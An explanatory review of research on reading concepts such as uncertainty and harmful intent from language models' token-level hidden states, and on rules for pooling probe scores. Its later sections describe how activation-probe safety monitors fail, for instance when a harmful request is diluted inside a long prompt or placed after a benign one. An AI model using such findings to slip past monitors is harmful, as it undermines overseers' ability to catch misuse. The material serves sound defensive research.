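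Some of this is what a reader would expect, but little in the word "her" suggests general uncertainty. Nobody asked readers to mark where they saw doubt, so there are no human marks to compare with the map. The appendix adds one response for each category, to prompts that Braun and colleagues wrote to produce that category. One prompt asks how many issues a "biweekly" newsletter has in a year. The appendix plots average each reading over ten neighbouring tokens, so they can't pick out one word. They also highlight the top tenth of the readings in each response, so even a perfectly confident answer would have highlighted words.

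The only comparison with human labels is for emotion, not uncertainty, and it scores whole comments instead of individual tokens. Braun and colleagues built emotion directions in the same way and tested them on 5,427 Reddit comments that people had labelled for emotion. They scored each comment at its last token, and the AUROC ranged from 73% for negative feeling in general to 80% for fear. This supports their method of constructing directions from words, but it is little evidence that readings at individual tokens are right.

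### Where training to express uncertainty changes a model

Researchers can also train a model to report its uncertainty at a known place and then examine what the training changed. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with two models in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained one to give a confidence score after its answer, and the other to write a special "uncertain" marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact.

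For the confidence score p, a number between 0 and 1, the reward was 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(−p²) = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q. A model therefore earns most by reporting its real chance of success. Training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy hardly changed.

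The other reward scheme gave a right answer 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer −2 without it and 0 with it. After training, the first marker could appear anywhere in a response, and 59% of wrong answers came with one, up from 38%. A probe on the hidden states around the first marker could predict whether the final answer would be wrong, and the signal was strongest in the middle layers. Researchers can therefore read uncertainty at the marker before the model gives its answer.

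To find where training had changed the models, Guo and colleagues compared each trained model with the original at every position of a response. They measured the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. The per-token change was concentrated where the models had been trained to produce a signal. It was largely confined to the digit of the confidence score in the first model, but was high at both the marker and the tokens around it in the second.

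When Guo and colleagues instead added up the divergence over all positions of each type, most of it lay in ordinary reasoning tokens. They point out that reasoning dominates the total simply because it contains so many tokens, so they treat the per-token comparison as the main one. Suppose a response has 500 reasoning tokens with a divergence of 0.02 each and one confidence digit with a divergence of 3. The digit's divergence is 150 times that of a reasoning token, but the reasoning tokens together account for 10 of the 13 units in total, or 77%.

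Neither figure directly shows where the model's uncertainty is. The reward depended on the confidence digit, so a large change there was almost inevitable. The changes in the reasoning might equally concern doubt, facts, format or style. In the marker experiment, accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, and the share of responses with a proper final answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

Comparing hidden states is more informative. Guo and colleagues measured how much training changed the geometry of the states at the digit, meaning which states lie close together and which lie far apart. The geometry barely changed in any layer. They conclude that the original model already represented its confidence and that training mostly taught it to report that confidence accurately. At the "uncertain" marker, the geometry changed progressively in the later layers, so that signal seems to have required a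 new representation. If they are right, a researcher who reads uncertainty at the marker is partly reading a state that training created.

### Separating a sentence's uncertainty from its tokens'

The methods described so far read uncertainty at a chosen token position. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the values at individual tokens as noisy measurements of the whole sentence's uncertainty. It uses a model that infers a person's intentions from images and text, such as why a shopper bought two products together.

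For each token of the model's reply, they take the hidden states from the last few layers and mix them in random proportions. They pass each mixture through the output layer, average the resulting probabilities and compute the entropy, u. This gives a sequence of token uncertainties from a single reply. The statistical model behind the estimate is

u = μ + residual

where μ is the uncertainty of the sentence, shared by all its tokens, and the residual is what remains at each token, with a variance σ².

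A small neural network reads the token values in order and makes a first estimate of μ, which we can call g, together with a weight ν that expresses how much to trust it. The method then updates the estimate with the average ū of the n token values:

updated estimate = (νg + nū) / (ν + n)

Suppose the first estimate is 0.6 with a weight of 5, and the token values average 0.2. For a reply of 5 tokens, the updated estimate is (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4. For a reply of 20 tokens, it is (3 + 4)/25 = 0.28. A longer reply brings the estimate closer to the plain average, unless the network gives the first estimate a larger weight. Token order affects the result only through the first estimate, because the update uses only the number, average and spread of the token values.

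The residual variance distinguishes an evenly uncertain sentence from one with the same average uncertainty but a single very uncertain word, because the second has a much larger spread. The final score adds an allowance for the imprecision of the estimate. This allowance grows with the spread, so the uneven sentence scores higher, all else being equal. However, the variance is also a single number for the whole sentence, so it can show that the uncertainty is concentrated somewhere but not at which token.

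The quantity μ is "sentence-level" only in the sense that it is the common level of many next-token entropies, so a choice between "Paris" and "It is Paris" could raise it even though the two mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues try to correct for this by training the estimator to rank replies by how far their meaning departs from a reference answer. The link to meaning therefore comes from the training labels, not from splitting the token values into a shared part and a residual.

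### The shape of uncertainty over a trace

An average also hides whether a model became more or less sure as it went on. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) keeps this information by treating uncertainty as a series of measurements over time. The paper studies five small models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and logic puzzles from ProntoQA.

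They computed three measures at every token. The first is predictive entropy. The second is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when p is 0.5. The third estimates how much p would change if the model's parameters were slightly different, as a sign of how well the training data supports the choice. They computed each measure once for the next token and once for the final answer the model would give, so every position also has an uncertainty about the whole answer.

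Five numbers summarize each of the six series: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A classifier then used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right. On the mathematics problems, its AUROC was between 73% and 81%, compared with 49% to 73% for Self-Certainty, a score that averages over the tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the profiles, because their classifier was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, while Self-Certainty uses no labels.

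Results on the logic puzzles were uneven. The largest model reached 80%, but two others reached only 52% and 55%, barely better than guessing. Most of the predictive power came from uncertainty about the next token. Uncertainty about the final answer, which is the concept of interest, did nearly as well when measured at each position.

The paper is inconsistent about how uncertainty typically changes over a trace. According to the abstract, uncertainty falls more steeply in correct traces, but the discussion associates a steeper slope with incorrect ones. The results for individual models mostly match the abstract, with uncertainty usually falling less in incorrect traces. The fall was more linear in correct traces for Llama 3.1, but more linear in incorrect traces for the models trained specifically for reasoning.

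Some of the slope's predictive power may also come from response length. Braun and colleagues found that wrong responses tend to be longer, and if uncertainty falls by the same amount over more tokens, the slope per token is shallower. Grünefeld and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 80% on the mathematics problems from the first 300 tokens alone, which suggests that signs of an error can appear well before the answer. But 300 tokens may cover most of the trace for models that solve school problems briefly.

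*Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Medina, Isufaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of how many different directions the hidden states of a whole response spread over, so it has no value at any single token. The measure is 0 if all the states point the same way and 1 if they all have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. The idea is that the states stay within a few directions when a model recalls a well-known fact and spread over more when it makes up an answer.

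They report that this spread is almost uncorrelated with token entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B answered trivia questions, some of its wrong answers had a wide spread even though their low entropy made the model look confident at individual tokens. Among answers with below-average entropy, the spread still separated many wrong ones from right ones. This is some evidence that the spread can indicate errors that the entropy of individual tokens does not. It is less clear that the spread measures uncertainty, because an answer that covers several topics might also spread over many directions.

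The combined score multiplies the entropy of the most uncertain tokens by 1 plus the spread of the hidden states. Since the spread lies between 0 and 1, it can at most double the score. A wrong answer with very low entropy at every token will therefore still get a low score, even if its hidden states spread widely.

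## Is a concept spread over many tokens or concentrated in a few?

Medina and colleagues found signs of error in the hidden states of a whole response, while Braun and colleagues read uncertainty at one marker. Calling only the first signal "distributed" would be ambiguous, because the word can mean three different things, each with different consequences for a probe that reads one token.

The same information may be repeated at many positions. In "Guten Morgen", either word is enough to show that the language is German, so a reader who misses one can still tell from the other.

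The tokens may instead carry partial evidence that adds up. Suppose a restaurant review contains the words "cold" and "slow". Either word could appear in praise, since beer should be cold and some meat is cooked slowly. If complaints and praise are equally common, and each word independently favours a complaint by 4 to 1, the two together favour it by 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

The information may also be present only in a combination of tokens. Suppose two inspectors each write "pass" or "fail", and all four pairs of verdicts are equally likely. The inspectors disagree when exactly one verdict is "pass", which is the exclusive-or of the two verdicts. Someone who sees only one verdict still has a 50% chance of guessing whether they disagree, but someone who sees both knows for certain.

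Mutual information puts numbers on this. It measures how much one thing reveals about another, and 1 bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely:

| | First token alone | Second token alone | Both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Partial evidence, each token right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging the tokens changes nothing when each one carries a perfect copy of the concept, and it strengthens the signal when each carries partial evidence. But it can hide a concept that depends on a combination of tokens, such as whether two inspectors agree. If "pass" counts as 1 and "fail" as 0, the average is 0.5 when the inspectors disagree and 0 or 1 when they agree. No single threshold separates the two cases, so a linear probe on the average fails.

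This describes where the disagreement appears in the text, but a model may represent it in the hidden state at one later token, as the conflict direction of Braun and colleagues suggests.

### Giving a concept a scope

Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) formalizes the idea of scope. A concept is a piece of information with a scope, which is the set of tokens it is about. A list of concepts is valid only if we can rebuild each token from the concepts whose scope includes it. To answer a question about some tokens, we have to read every concept whose scope overlaps them, and a good list keeps that reading short for every possible question.

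Suppose a two-word greeting is equally likely to be in German or French, and each word is one of two equally likely words in that language. The greeting contains 3 bits: one for the language and one for each choice of word. If we store each word separately, each takes 2 bits, and answering a question about both requires reading 4 bits because we read the language twice. If we store the language once, with both tokens as its scope, answering the same question requires reading 3.

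The result is different for the inspectors' disagreement. The verdicts share no information, so the best list stores each at its own token, where a question about one verdict takes 1 bit to answer. Adding the disagreement as a concept about both tokens would raise that to 2 bits. The theory therefore gives a scope to shared information but not to a concept that exists only in a combination. A cruder method, which defines the scope as every token that correlates with the concept, would find no tokens. Both approaches would miss doubt that arises because two confident statements conflict.

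### Averaging over generated text

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) tested whether any one token holds as much of a text's meaning as the average of all its tokens. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption without seeing the image, and the researchers recorded its last-layer hidden state at each of those tokens.

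They needed a standard of meaning that did not come from the language model, so they used the images. A vision model, DINOv2, turned each image into a vector. If the language model has captured what the captions describe, its states for two captions should be similar when their images have similar vectors.

Kernel alignment measures this agreement. For captions i and j, let u be the language model's vectors and v the vision model's. The two tables of similarities are

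K(i, j) = u(i)·u(j) and L(i, j) = v(i)·v(j)

Wang and colleagues drop each caption's similarity to itself and centre both tables, which removes differences in the general level of similarity. The alignment is then

Σ K′L′ / √(ΣK′² × ΣL′²)

where the sums run over all pairs and the primes mark the centred tables. It behaves like a correlation: it is 1 if the tables match up to scale and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two lighthouses and a wedding cake would raise it if both models placed the lighthouses together and the cake far away.

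| Summary of the 128 generated tokens | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.411 |
| Largest value of each vector entry | 0.351 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.293 |
| Best single position | 0.291 |

The average did better than any individual position, including in smaller tests with other language and vision models. Any mixture of regions seemed to help. When Wang and colleagues divided the text into thirds and tried 210 ways of weighting them, the best alignment came from a blend of all three. They found the same pattern for mathematics problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins, using worked solutions or protein structures as the standard for comparison.

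However, "best single position" means the same position in all 1,024 texts. Token 60 might be part of the building's name in one text and part of the repeated request in another. The study did not test readings taken at the subject's name in each text, which might do much better. The result shows that no fixed position matches the average, but a token chosen separately for each text still might.

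Averaging the prompt's tokens, by contrast, gave an alignment of only 0.184, about the same as the best single tokens near its end. This is consistent with causal attention, because the early tokens of a caption can't use information from later ones, so including them would dilute the average. Some of the gap between 0.184 and 0.410 may come from the choice of layer. The main comparisons use the last layer, but Wang and colleagues found that prompt tokens align best in the middle of the network.

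### Does averaging only remove noise?

Averaging reduces noise, whether or not meaning is distributed across tokens. If 128 tokens all carried the same signal plus independent noise of equal size, averaging them would shrink the noise by a factor of about 11. The average would then outperform single tokens even though no token contributed anything the others lacked.

Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged states 100 times. The noisy versions aligned less well with the images than the clean average did. They then paired each caption with another caption's image, and the clean average lost its advantage. They conclude that reducing noise cannot by itself explain the benefit of averaging.

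Shuffling the images as a control removed the benefit of averaging, so averaging doesn't raise the alignment between just any two sets of vectors, related or not. But every token could hold a noisy copy of the same information about the scene. Averaging would then reduce the noise, and shuffling the images would still remove the benefit.

Other tests in the paper bear more directly on whether tokens carry different parts of the meaning. A blend of texts describing different regions of an image aligned better with the whole image than any one of the texts did. The texts clearly complement each other, but they came from different captions, so the result shows that averages can combine partial information, not that tokens within one text hold different parts of it. Blending three independent responses to the same caption also helped, but so would blending noisy copies of the same information.

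Wang and colleagues also shuffled the words of each generated text and ran the model on the result. Alignment fell but stayed above chance, so the average captures some information that comes from vocabulary alone and some that depends on word order.

The benefit of averaging also depends on which model wrote the text. When Qwen3 was given text by another model, OLMo3, averaging over more tokens first raised the alignment and then lowered it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later tokens contradicted what Qwen3 had learned. In one case, OLMo3's text placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario. If that is the reason, averaging over more tokens can add errors as well as evidence.

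### A few tokens with very high scores

Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *SuperActivators*, where they looked for single concepts such as joy or sarcasm. They scored each token with a concept direction and compared tokens inside passages labelled with the concept to tokens from texts or images that did not contain it.

Scores for tokens from texts with and without the concept overlapped heavily. In a comment labelled for joy, a few tokens scored very high, but many others in the labelled passage scored no higher than tokens from joyless texts. In deeper layers the two groups separated, but only because scores rose sharply for a small share of the labelled tokens while the rest stayed about the same. The high-scoring tokens did not cluster at any particular position.

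The overlap has two possible explanations. The model may represent joy weakly at most tokens of a joyful passage, or the labels may mark too many tokens as joyful, because they cover every word of a passage, even "for". We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, and both may be true.

Goldberg and colleagues call the highest-scoring tokens SuperActivators and use them to detect the concept. They pool the labelled tokens from all the validation texts and set a threshold that only the top few per cent exceed. A new text counts as containing the concept if at least one of its tokens exceeds the threshold. The threshold has to be strict because one that 2% of unrelated tokens exceed would flag about 64% of unrelated 50-token texts, if their tokens scored independently.

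They tested the detector on four image collections and three text collections, and compared it with other ways of using the same directions and with simply asking the model whether the concept was present. These are F1 scores out of 100 for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on the texts and on COCO, a collection of photographs:

| | Sarcasm | iSarcasm | GoEmotions | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 66 | 89 | 37 | 61 |
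| Last token | 68 | 72 | 31 | 68 |
| Average of tokens | 66 | 79 | 19 | 55 |
| Summary vector for the whole input | 74 | 91 | 32 | 57 |
| Asking the model | 68 | 79 | 25 | 69 |
| SuperActivators | 87 | 92 | 46 | 83 |

The detector was also best on the remaining image collections. On iSarcasm, its lead of one point is within the margin of error. On GoEmotions, the average did worse than a token chosen at random. The data may partly explain this. Token-level labels for text are scarce, so Goldberg and colleagues constructed or augmented all three text collections. If the added text is neutral, it dilutes an average but barely changes the highest score.

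The share of tokens needed depends on the concept. The detector usually worked best with the top 2% to 10% of labelled tokens, and a fixed 10% did nearly as well as a threshold tuned for each concept. For the sarcasm dataset iSarcasm, the best share was 40%. Sarcasm may be more evenly spread across tokens than joy, or the dataset may mark it differently.

The same tokens also helped to locate the concept. An attribution method estimates how much each token contributes to some target. Goldberg and colleagues ran nine such methods with each of two targets, the general concept direction and the average state of the SuperActivators in the given text. On iSarcasm, using Gemma-2-9B, the maps matched the human labels with an F1 of 72 to 81 for the general direction and 84 to 94 for the SuperActivators. On COCO the gains were smaller, and two methods showed no gain.

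This result complicates the idea that the concept sits in a few tokens. The attribution methods started from the peaks and recovered most of the labelled passage, so the surrounding words contributed to the states at the peaks. Part of the gain may come simply from avoiding false alarms, because texts without a SuperActivator automatically count as having no relevant tokens.

### Two measurements that look contradictory

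An average can beat every single position even though a detector works best with a handful of tokens, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared whole texts. That comparison depends on many properties of a scene, such as the building, the weather, the setting and the colours, and an average keeps some information about each. Goldberg and colleagues tested for one property at a time, so tokens unrelated to that property only add noise.

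Suppose a 100-token description mentions a dog once, and the token "dog" scores 10 on a dog direction while the others score around zero. The average score is about 0.1, which is easy to mistake for noise, while the highest is 10. But keeping only the "dog" token would discard the other details needed to compare this scene with a thousand others.

Taking the maximum outperformed the alternatives in one study but not in the other, and the two studies computed it differently. Goldberg and colleagues took the highest concept score, which comes from a single token. Wang and colleagues took the largest value of each vector entry separately, so their maximum combines values from many tokens and doesn't match the state at any one of them.

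### Does the last token of a word or name stand for all of it?

Researchers often study a word or name made of several tokens by reading the model's state at the last token, assuming that the model has gathered the meaning there. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested this by merging the states of all the tokens in a word or phrase into one vector at a chosen layer, then letting the model continue with the shorter sequence. In the main task, the model had to name a term from its definition, and they used only questions it had answered correctly before the change.

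Keeping only the state of a word's last token tests whether that token represents the whole word. When Aljaafari and colleagues did this in Llama 3 8B a quarter of the way through the layers, the model lost 95% of its correct answers, compared with 6% when they averaged the word's tokens. Three quarters of the way through, the losses were 60% and 3%. They conclude that the model composes meaning across many positions and layers instead of building stable units.

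The size of the effect varies widely between models. The paper reports losses above 90% in early layers "across models", but its results show this only for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. For GPT-2 large and Qwen 3B, keeping the last token caused losses of 15% to 23% in the early layers. In Qwen's first layers, averaging was nearly as harmful.

Their controls also leave some doubt about fragmentation. Accuracy was much lower after merging random groups of tokens than after merging the tokens of real words. A quarter of the way through GPT-2 large, it was 37% for random groups and 92% for words. Tokens within a word must therefore share something that the model can still use after they are merged. When they copied the merged vector back to every position of the word, accuracy fell to 10%. They take this as a sign that the model relies on details at each position, but the drop could also occur because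 models rarely encounter a row of identical vectors.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the hidden state at a name's last token and fed it back into the model with a learned vector that prompts the model to write out the name. With no other context, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences. Frequency in the training data mattered more than length, so the hidden state at the last token of a common name often holds the whole name.

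When the model could also see the original text, it reproduced 93% of the names. The last token of a rare name may therefore work as a pointer that lets the model find the name and copy it, without containing every letter itself. For random sequences the figure rose only to 19%, so the model doesn't do this for just any group of tokens.

Morand and colleagues also averaged the states over all the tokens of a name. This made the spelling easier to recover, as we would expect if each token keeps part of it. When they averaged before the first layer, the model could lose the order of the tokens and write "YALIT" for "ITALY". But averaging made it harder to get from a landmark to its country with a linear map, so the facts linked to a name are easier to read at its last token.

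These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Aljaafari and colleagues accept that the last token can represent a whole name or number, but they object to extending this to language in general. Morand and colleagues' poor results on random sequences support that objection. Neither study tested whether the last token of an ordinary phrase such as "hard to say" carries the doubt that the whole phrase expresses.

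### A concept at tokens that have nothing to do with it

In the examples so far, the concept has always had some basis in the surrounding text. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first released in October 2025 alongside Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models*) removed that basis. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, and in other runs told them not to think about the word.

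To detect the word in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey first built a direction for each of 50 words. Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the state just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. Each direction comes from a single token position, but the experiment used it to read every token of the copied sentence. The states aligned more closely with the word's direction when the model was told to think about the word. The copied text was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

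Kowalski and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) and found the effect in every one. The instruction "think about" raised the concept's score at nearly every token of the sentence, and "think intensely about" raised it further. With "do not think about", the score stayed close to its level in runs without any instruction. All three instructions name the word, so if attention merely carried it forward from the prompt, the score should have risen with "do not think about" too.

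This is the clearest case of a concept copied at many positions. It also shows that a high probe score at a token isn't necessarily evidence about that token. A probe for "aquarium" could respond at every word of a sentence about tax law, and a map of the scores would wrongly suggest that the sentence was about aquariums. Similarly, a model's activations might represent uncertainty about its answer even in sentences that express none.

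A concept that rises at nearly every token does not fit well with the account of Goldberg and colleagues, who describe sparse peaks as a general property of how these models encode meaning. The study designs explain part of the difference. Kowalski and colleagues compared the same sentence with and without the instruction, so they could detect a small rise at each token even if tokens differ widely. Goldberg and colleagues compared different texts, where the two groups would overlap too much for the same small rise to be visible. A concept can therefore be present at almost every token but detectable in a new text at only a few.

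## How should token scores be combined into one score for a text?

A probe gives one score per token, but many uses need one score per text. A company screening requests to its model must decide whether to flag a whole conversation, and a user may want to know whether an answer is doubtful. The rule for combining token scores, called the pooling rule, can change the result, because some concepts raise the scores of a few tokens a lot and others raise many scores a little.

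### The rules and their assumptions

Let zₜ be the score of token t, hₜ its hidden state and T the number of tokens in the text. These are the main rules:

| Rule | Score for the text | Implicit assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | zₜ at t = T | The model has gathered the concept by the end |
| Mean | Σ zₜ / T | Every token counts equally |
| Max | max zₜ | One token is enough |
| Softmax | Σ pₜzₜ, where pₜ = exp(zₜ/φ) / Σ exp(zₜ/φ) | High-scoring tokens matter most |
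| Attention | Σ aₜzₜ, where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₜ) | A second learned direction, q, can pick out the tokens that matter |
| Max of rolling means | max mₜ, where mₜ is the mean of the M scores up to token t | The concept fills a short passage |
| Top K windows | Mean of the K largest mₜ | Several windows contain strong evidence |

The softmax rule has a temperature, φ. When φ is very large, all tokens get nearly the same weight and the rule approaches the mean. When φ is close to zero, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the weight and the rule approaches the max.

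The attention rule sets a token's weight separately from its score. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. In one prompt, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the attention weights were largest at "research" and "purposes", which had low scores, so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

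When training labels describe whole texts, the pooling rule also determines how much each token contributes to the probe's weights. With the mean, all tokens contribute equally, including those unrelated to the concept, while with the max, only the highest-scoring token in each text contributes. Researchers can train a probe with one rule and score new texts with another, which makes some published comparisons harder to interpret.

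### One strong token or many weak ones

Suppose two texts have 100 tokens each. In text A, one token near the middle scores 6 and the rest score 0. In text B, every token scores 0.5.

| Rule | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Max | 6 | 0.5 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | 4.82 | 0.5 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Max of rolling means, M = 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Max of rolling means, M = 40 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
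| Top 8 windows, M = 16 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

Mean pooling ranks text B first, and max pooling ranks text A first. Either ranking could be right. For example, text A might be a long list of recipes with one question about poison, and text B might be a letter with a faintly resentful tone throughout.

A rule's settings can affect the ranking as much as the choice of rule. Raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 5 reverses the ranking, and so does widening the rolling window from 10 tokens to 40. Attention is not in the table because its result depends on q. A would score 6 if q put all the weight on the high-scoring token, and 0.06 if q weighted every token equally.

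Averaging the top eight windows gives A the same score as taking the single best window of that width. Successive windows overlap, so 16 of them contain the token that scores 6, and each of the eight best has a mean of 0.375.

### Dilution and lucky highs

Real token scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose this noise is independent at each token and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept adds s to the scores of k tokens. The mean then rises by ks/T, while the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√T. The text therefore stands out by

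k·s/√T

standard deviations. With k = 4 and s = 3, this is 1.2 for a text of 100 tokens and 0.12 for one of 10,000. To get back to 1.2 in the longer text, each of the four tokens would need a signal of 30.

Taking the maximum keeps the signal at full strength, but a longer text has more chances of a high score by luck. The highest of T noise values is on average at most √(2 ln T), which is 3.0 for 100 tokens, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million. A concept that adds 10 to a single token would be easy to detect at all three lengths. A concept that adds 3 to each of four tokens would not be easy to detect in a text of 10,000 tokens, because the highest of those four scores averages about 4.0 and the highest of 10,000 noise values averages about 3.9.

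Windows help when the four tokens are adjacent. The mean of a window of M tokens that contains them stands out by ks/√M standard deviations, which is 6.0 for a window of 4 tokens, 3.8 for 10 and 1.9 for 40. By chance alone, the highest window mean in a text of 10,000 tokens reaches at most 4.3 standard deviations on average. A window that matches the length of the phrase can therefore detect a signal that both the mean and the max would miss, but a much wider window would dilute it.

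The mean works better than the maximum for a sustained signal. If the concept adds 0.3 to every token's score, the mean rises by 3 of its own standard deviations at 100 tokens and by 30 at 10,000. The maximum rises by only 0.3 at either length.

Softmax and attention weights can also become diluted in long texts. If one token's exponent in the weighting formula exceeds all the others by 6, its share of the weight in a text of T tokens is e⁶/(e⁶ + T − 1). That is 80% for 100 tokens, 4% for 10,000 and 0.04% for a million. To keep half the weight, the token needs a lead of about ln T, or 13.8 at a million tokens. Training only on short texts doesn't require a probe to learn such a large lead.

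These calculations are optimistic because neighbouring tokens often have similar scores, so the noise in a mean shrinks more slowly than 1/√T. Certain words also get much higher scores than you would expect from a normal distribution, which is a particular problem when taking the max.

### Conversations of a few hundred tokens

McKenzie and colleagues compared every rule in the table except the top K windows. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, using hidden states from one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical dialogues, mental health posts and requests to use software tools.

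Attention, softmax and the mean did best and differed only slightly. The mean was strongest when there were few training examples. The last token did poorly throughout. The max and the max of rolling means came close to the best rules on one set of medical conversations, where McKenzie and colleagues suggest the stakes may depend on specific words. They think attention, softmax and the mean did better overall because the stakes of a conversation often depend on every token.

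But the hidden state at the last token can also depend on every token, so this does not fully explain its poor result. The model may not have represented the stakes of the conversation there, or it may have represented them in a form that a probe trained on conversations generated by GPT-4o could not detect in real ones.

When the threshold allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model that classified the text directly caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues also saw signs of dilution in prompts they wrote by hand. For example, putting a harmful request after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona could lower the attention probe's score.

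### One request in a million tokens

Dilution is a much bigger problem in very long texts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect harmful cybersecurity requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on short prompts because long ones take a lot of computation to process. They made the long test prompts by surrounding a harmful or harmless request with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

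| Pooling rule | Long harmful prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Max of a running average, trained with the mean | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Max, trained with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Max, trained with the max | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Max of rolling means, with attention inside each window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

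The first two rows are the most direct comparison, because both rules use a linear probe trained the same way and differ only in how they score new texts. The running average gives half the weight to the newest token, a quarter to the one before, and so on. Using its maximum as the text's score cut misses from 99.1% to 1.7% but raised false alarms from 0.5% to 13.6%. The same trade-off is more extreme in the results for attention training.

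The "max" rows in the table use a variant called MultiMax, which scores every token along several learned directions and adds up the highest score for each direction. Each extra direction adds another maximum that could be high by chance. The false-alarm rate on long prompts reached 82% in one version with 20 directions but was only 6.5% in another, so the number of directions cannot be the only cause.

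Rolling windows of ten tokens gave a much better balance. This fits the calculation above, since a request is a short run of neighbouring tokens. Attention also did well once the training data included long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues report that this made training 22 times as expensive. Their results show no false alarms and a great many misses for attention on long texts, although they say at one point that it causes too many false alarms there.

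The miss rates depend on the thresholds as well as on dilution. Kramár and colleagues set each threshold on short prompts and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. When token scores are averaged, a brief request contributes ks/T to the text's score, which would be close to zero in a long prompt even without noise. A lower threshold might catch some of the 99.1% that were missed, though noise limits how many.

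The test also favours rules that detect short passages, because each harmful prompt contained a single request surrounded by unrelated code. When Kramár and colleagues trained and tested probes on public datasets with similar training and test texts, attention did very well.

### False alarms from single terms

A rule that can detect one important word can also react to one misleading word. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a prompt in which someone asked whether it was wrong to have gone through the "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. Their attention probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when they removed the word "emergency". Attention weights therefore don't protect against such errors if the learned q gives the misleading word a high weight.

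The Gemini probes had the same problem on a larger scale. The linear probe falsely flagged 8% of harmless conversations about computer security when it used the mean, and 75% when it used the maximum of the running average. But it missed 63% of the harmful conversations with the mean, compared with 5% with the maximum.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied these false alarms in conversations about biology and chemistry, where experts and people planning harm use many of the same terms. They started with an earlier method that averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and gives the highest-scoring windows the most weight in training. They found that a few technical terms could dominate its decisions. For example, it flagged a novelist's request for names of fictional diseases because the request contained "Neo-Ebola".

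Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows during training. They combined it with a penalty on how much the window scores vary within a text:

penalty = Σ pₜ(mₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here mₜ is the mean score of the window that ends at token t, pₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with mₜ, and μ is the weighted average of the window scores. A harmless text with one sharp peak has a large penalty, so training favours a probe with smoother scores. He and colleagues applied the penalty only to harmless texts, because a harmful conversation can contain innocent text between passages of evidence. Applying it to all texts generally made detection worse.

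They measured the results with log-space AUROC, which puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. It therefore reflects how well a detector works when false alarms have to be rare. These are the averages over two biology test sets, in per cent:

| Rule used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max of rolling means, with attention | 56.50 | 55.23 | 73.20 |
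| Softmax over windows | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Top 8 windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top 8 windows and penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

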